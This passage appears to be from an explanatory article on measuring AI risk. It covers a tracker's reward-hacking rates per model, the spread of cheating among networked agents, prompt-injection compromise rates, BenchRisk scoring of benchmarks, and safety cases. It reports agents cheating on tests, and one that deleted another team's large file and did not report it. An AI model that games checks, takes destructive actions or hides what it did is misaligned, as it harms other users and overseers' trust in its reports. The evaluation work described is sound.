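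Thomas and Uminsky recommend using several metrics because it is harder to game all of them at once. But Piorkowski and colleagues argue that choosing even one suitable measure of a risk is hard, and that people need expertise to interpret several, especially when the measures conflict.

### One cheating rate for each model

The AI security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. The tracker gives each of 20 models a single rate for "reward hacking", the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times.

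| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These figures are useful to a buyer. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is very unlikely to be due to chance, and someone who plans to leave an agent unsupervised has good reason to avoid the models at the bottom. Differences near the top are less certain. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate could be close to that of GPT-6.2 Sol or Gemini 4 Neon.

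An average over scenarios doesn't show where the cheating happens. A model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24 scores 4%, and so does a model that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario. As with the steady and erratic agents, the first model is easier to make safe. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, so a buyer who reads them can often tell which kind of model it is.

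The rate also leaves out severity. In one test, Gray Swan asked an agent to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion. The rate counts this as one cheat, the same as a trick that fools a scoring program and harms nobody.

User reports suggest that the severity of incidents varies a good deal. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, 6% of them about reward hacking. An AI classifier rated 40.7% of the incidents as doing no real damage and 3.4% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and people may be less likely to post about trivial incidents. According to The Decoder, AISI warns that more capable models could do more harm by cheating even if they cheat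 no more often.

How often an agent cheats can also depend on the agents around it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A company that runs hundreds of agents together therefore cannot assume that they will cheat as rarely as they did when tested separately.

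Cheating is only one of the 17 things the tracker measures, and the ranking changes with the hazard. In an indirect prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that 15 attacks had a 94.3% chance of compromising Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, but only a 2.3% chance of compromising Gemini 4 Argon, the best performer. Yet Google's Gemini 4 models had cheating rates between 8.0% and 19.5%. A buyer whose agent will read strangers' emails might reasonably care more about prompt injection than about cheating.

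Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top" in safety. Such a race would make the cheating rate a target. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them. It pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it sells private evaluations to AI developers.

### Scoring the benchmarks

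Benchmarks can also mislead people who rely on them. McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) created a score for this risk, BenchRisk, in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*. They studied 26 benchmarks for language models and listed 57 ways a benchmark could lead someone to a wrong decision, along with 196 countermeasures.

Each failure mode has a severity between 0 and 1 and an initial likelihood of 1. Its risk is severity × likelihood. A countermeasure lowers one or both, and the benchmark gets points equal to the drop in risk. For example, developers who can run a benchmark as often as they like may tune their models to it, a failure mode with a severity of 0.8. Restricting on-demand testing lowers the likelihood from 1 to 0.3, so the risk falls from 0.8 to 0.24 and the benchmark gets 0.56 points.

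McGregor and colleagues convert the points to a scale from 0 to 100 on five dimensions, then publish the average and the lowest score:

| | AILuminate | WinoGrande | BIG-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longevity (does it stay useful over time?) | 75 | 4 | 22 |
| Correctness | 77 | 68 | 46 |
| Comprehensiveness | 51 | 33 | 24 |
| Consistency | 81 | 86 | 43 |
| Intelligibility | 86 | 65 | 39 |
| Average | 74 | 51 | 35 |
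| Lowest | 51 | 4 | 22 |

WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, ranks third of the 26 benchmarks by average but joint 18th by lowest score. BIG-Bench, a broad collection of tasks, rises from 18th by average to fifth by lowest score. The lowest score is probably the better guide for someone about to rely on a benchmark, because consistent scoring is little help if developers have trained their models on the questions.

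Most of the benchmarks did badly on longevity because their makers had published the questions so that other researchers could repeat the tests. Keeping questions private helps only to a degree. The organisers of the ARC-AGI reasoning competitions did so, but they suspect that about 10,000 scored attempts over four years still let competitors tune their systems to the test. A private tracker that tests every new model could eventually face the same problem.

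Sixteen of the 26 benchmarks also had no countermeasure against defining their task more broadly than their tests covered. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 72 specify which risks they leave out.

BenchRisk has the problems of any composite score. Its severities and the effects of countermeasures are expert estimates. When five of the researchers separately checked one benchmark for all 196 countermeasures, all five agreed on only 117. AILuminate, the highest scorer, shares authors with BenchRisk, and the list of failure modes came partly from building AILuminate. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that this may favour the benchmarks they studied first.

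BenchRisk's scores showed no significant relationship with those of BetterBench, an earlier rating of benchmark quality. BetterBench rates benchmarks higher for making test data accessible, which helps researchers, while BenchRisk rates them higher for keeping the data private, which helps buyers.

### Alternatives to a single score

Separate limits prevent a good result on one measure from offsetting a bad result on another. If the hospital required at least 90% accuracy, at most 12% errors in any group and at most 2 severe failures per 10,000 messages, only R would pass. However, checking a limit on rare failures requires a large test. If R's figure comes from 10,000 messages, its one severe failure is compatible with a true rate of up to 4.7 per 10,000. To be confident that R meets the limit, the hospital would need about 23,500 messages with no more than one severe failure.

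Limits also don't rank the systems that pass, and they give developers little reason to do better than the minimum. A developer can abuse them by changing definitions. If Q's developer persuaded the graders to call four of its six severe failures "moderate", Q would pass every limit without becoming safer.

A profile publishes all the measures and no overall score. This suits readers with different needs, such as a regulator checking a legal requirement and a manager deciding whether a system is worth its price. But each reader has to weigh the measures, which takes time and expertise, and two readers may reach different decisions from the same profile. A developer can abuse a profile by leaving out bad results or burying them in a long list. This is harder if someone else sets the list in advance. Gray Swan's tracker is close to a profile, but in early December 2026 it had 16 results for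 GPT-6.2 Astra and only 8 for Gemini 4 Neon, so buyers could not compare the two on every measure.

A composite score published with its parts gives a quick ranking and lets readers apply their own weights. NIST's robustness index works this way. Publishing the parts takes little extra work, but people may quote the composite without them. Piorkowski and colleagues compare this to news reports that one candidate is "beating" another when the gap in the polls is within the margin of error. The weights are also easy to abuse. P's developer could count accuracy as half, Q's could use equal weights, and R's could choose the stricter scale for severe failures. Each could then claim first place while reporting every part truthfully. Showing the ranking under several weightings would reveal how much it depends on the developer's choice.

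Engineers use the term "safety case" for a written argument, based on evidence, that a particular risk is low enough. The hospital might claim in its safety case that R will lead to fewer than one case of severe harm a year. If R sorts 50,000 messages a year, it should make about 5 severe failures. If nurses catch nine in ten of those in time, about one patient every two years would come to harm. A critic can challenge a particular step, for example by asking whether nurses will stay as alert once they trust the system.

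Safety cases take specialists a long time to write and are hard to compare. The author can also start from the conclusion and look only for evidence that supports it. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had already assumed it was safe, and missed the danger. An outside reviewer can reduce this problem, as METR did when it examined Anthropic's case that its models posed a low risk.

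The hospital could combine these methods by rejecting any system that exceeds its limit on severe failures and ranking the rest by expected harm. It could also publish the measures and reasoning behind both steps. It should set the limit and the weight it gives each type of error before it sees any results, as the EU AI Act requires for test thresholds.
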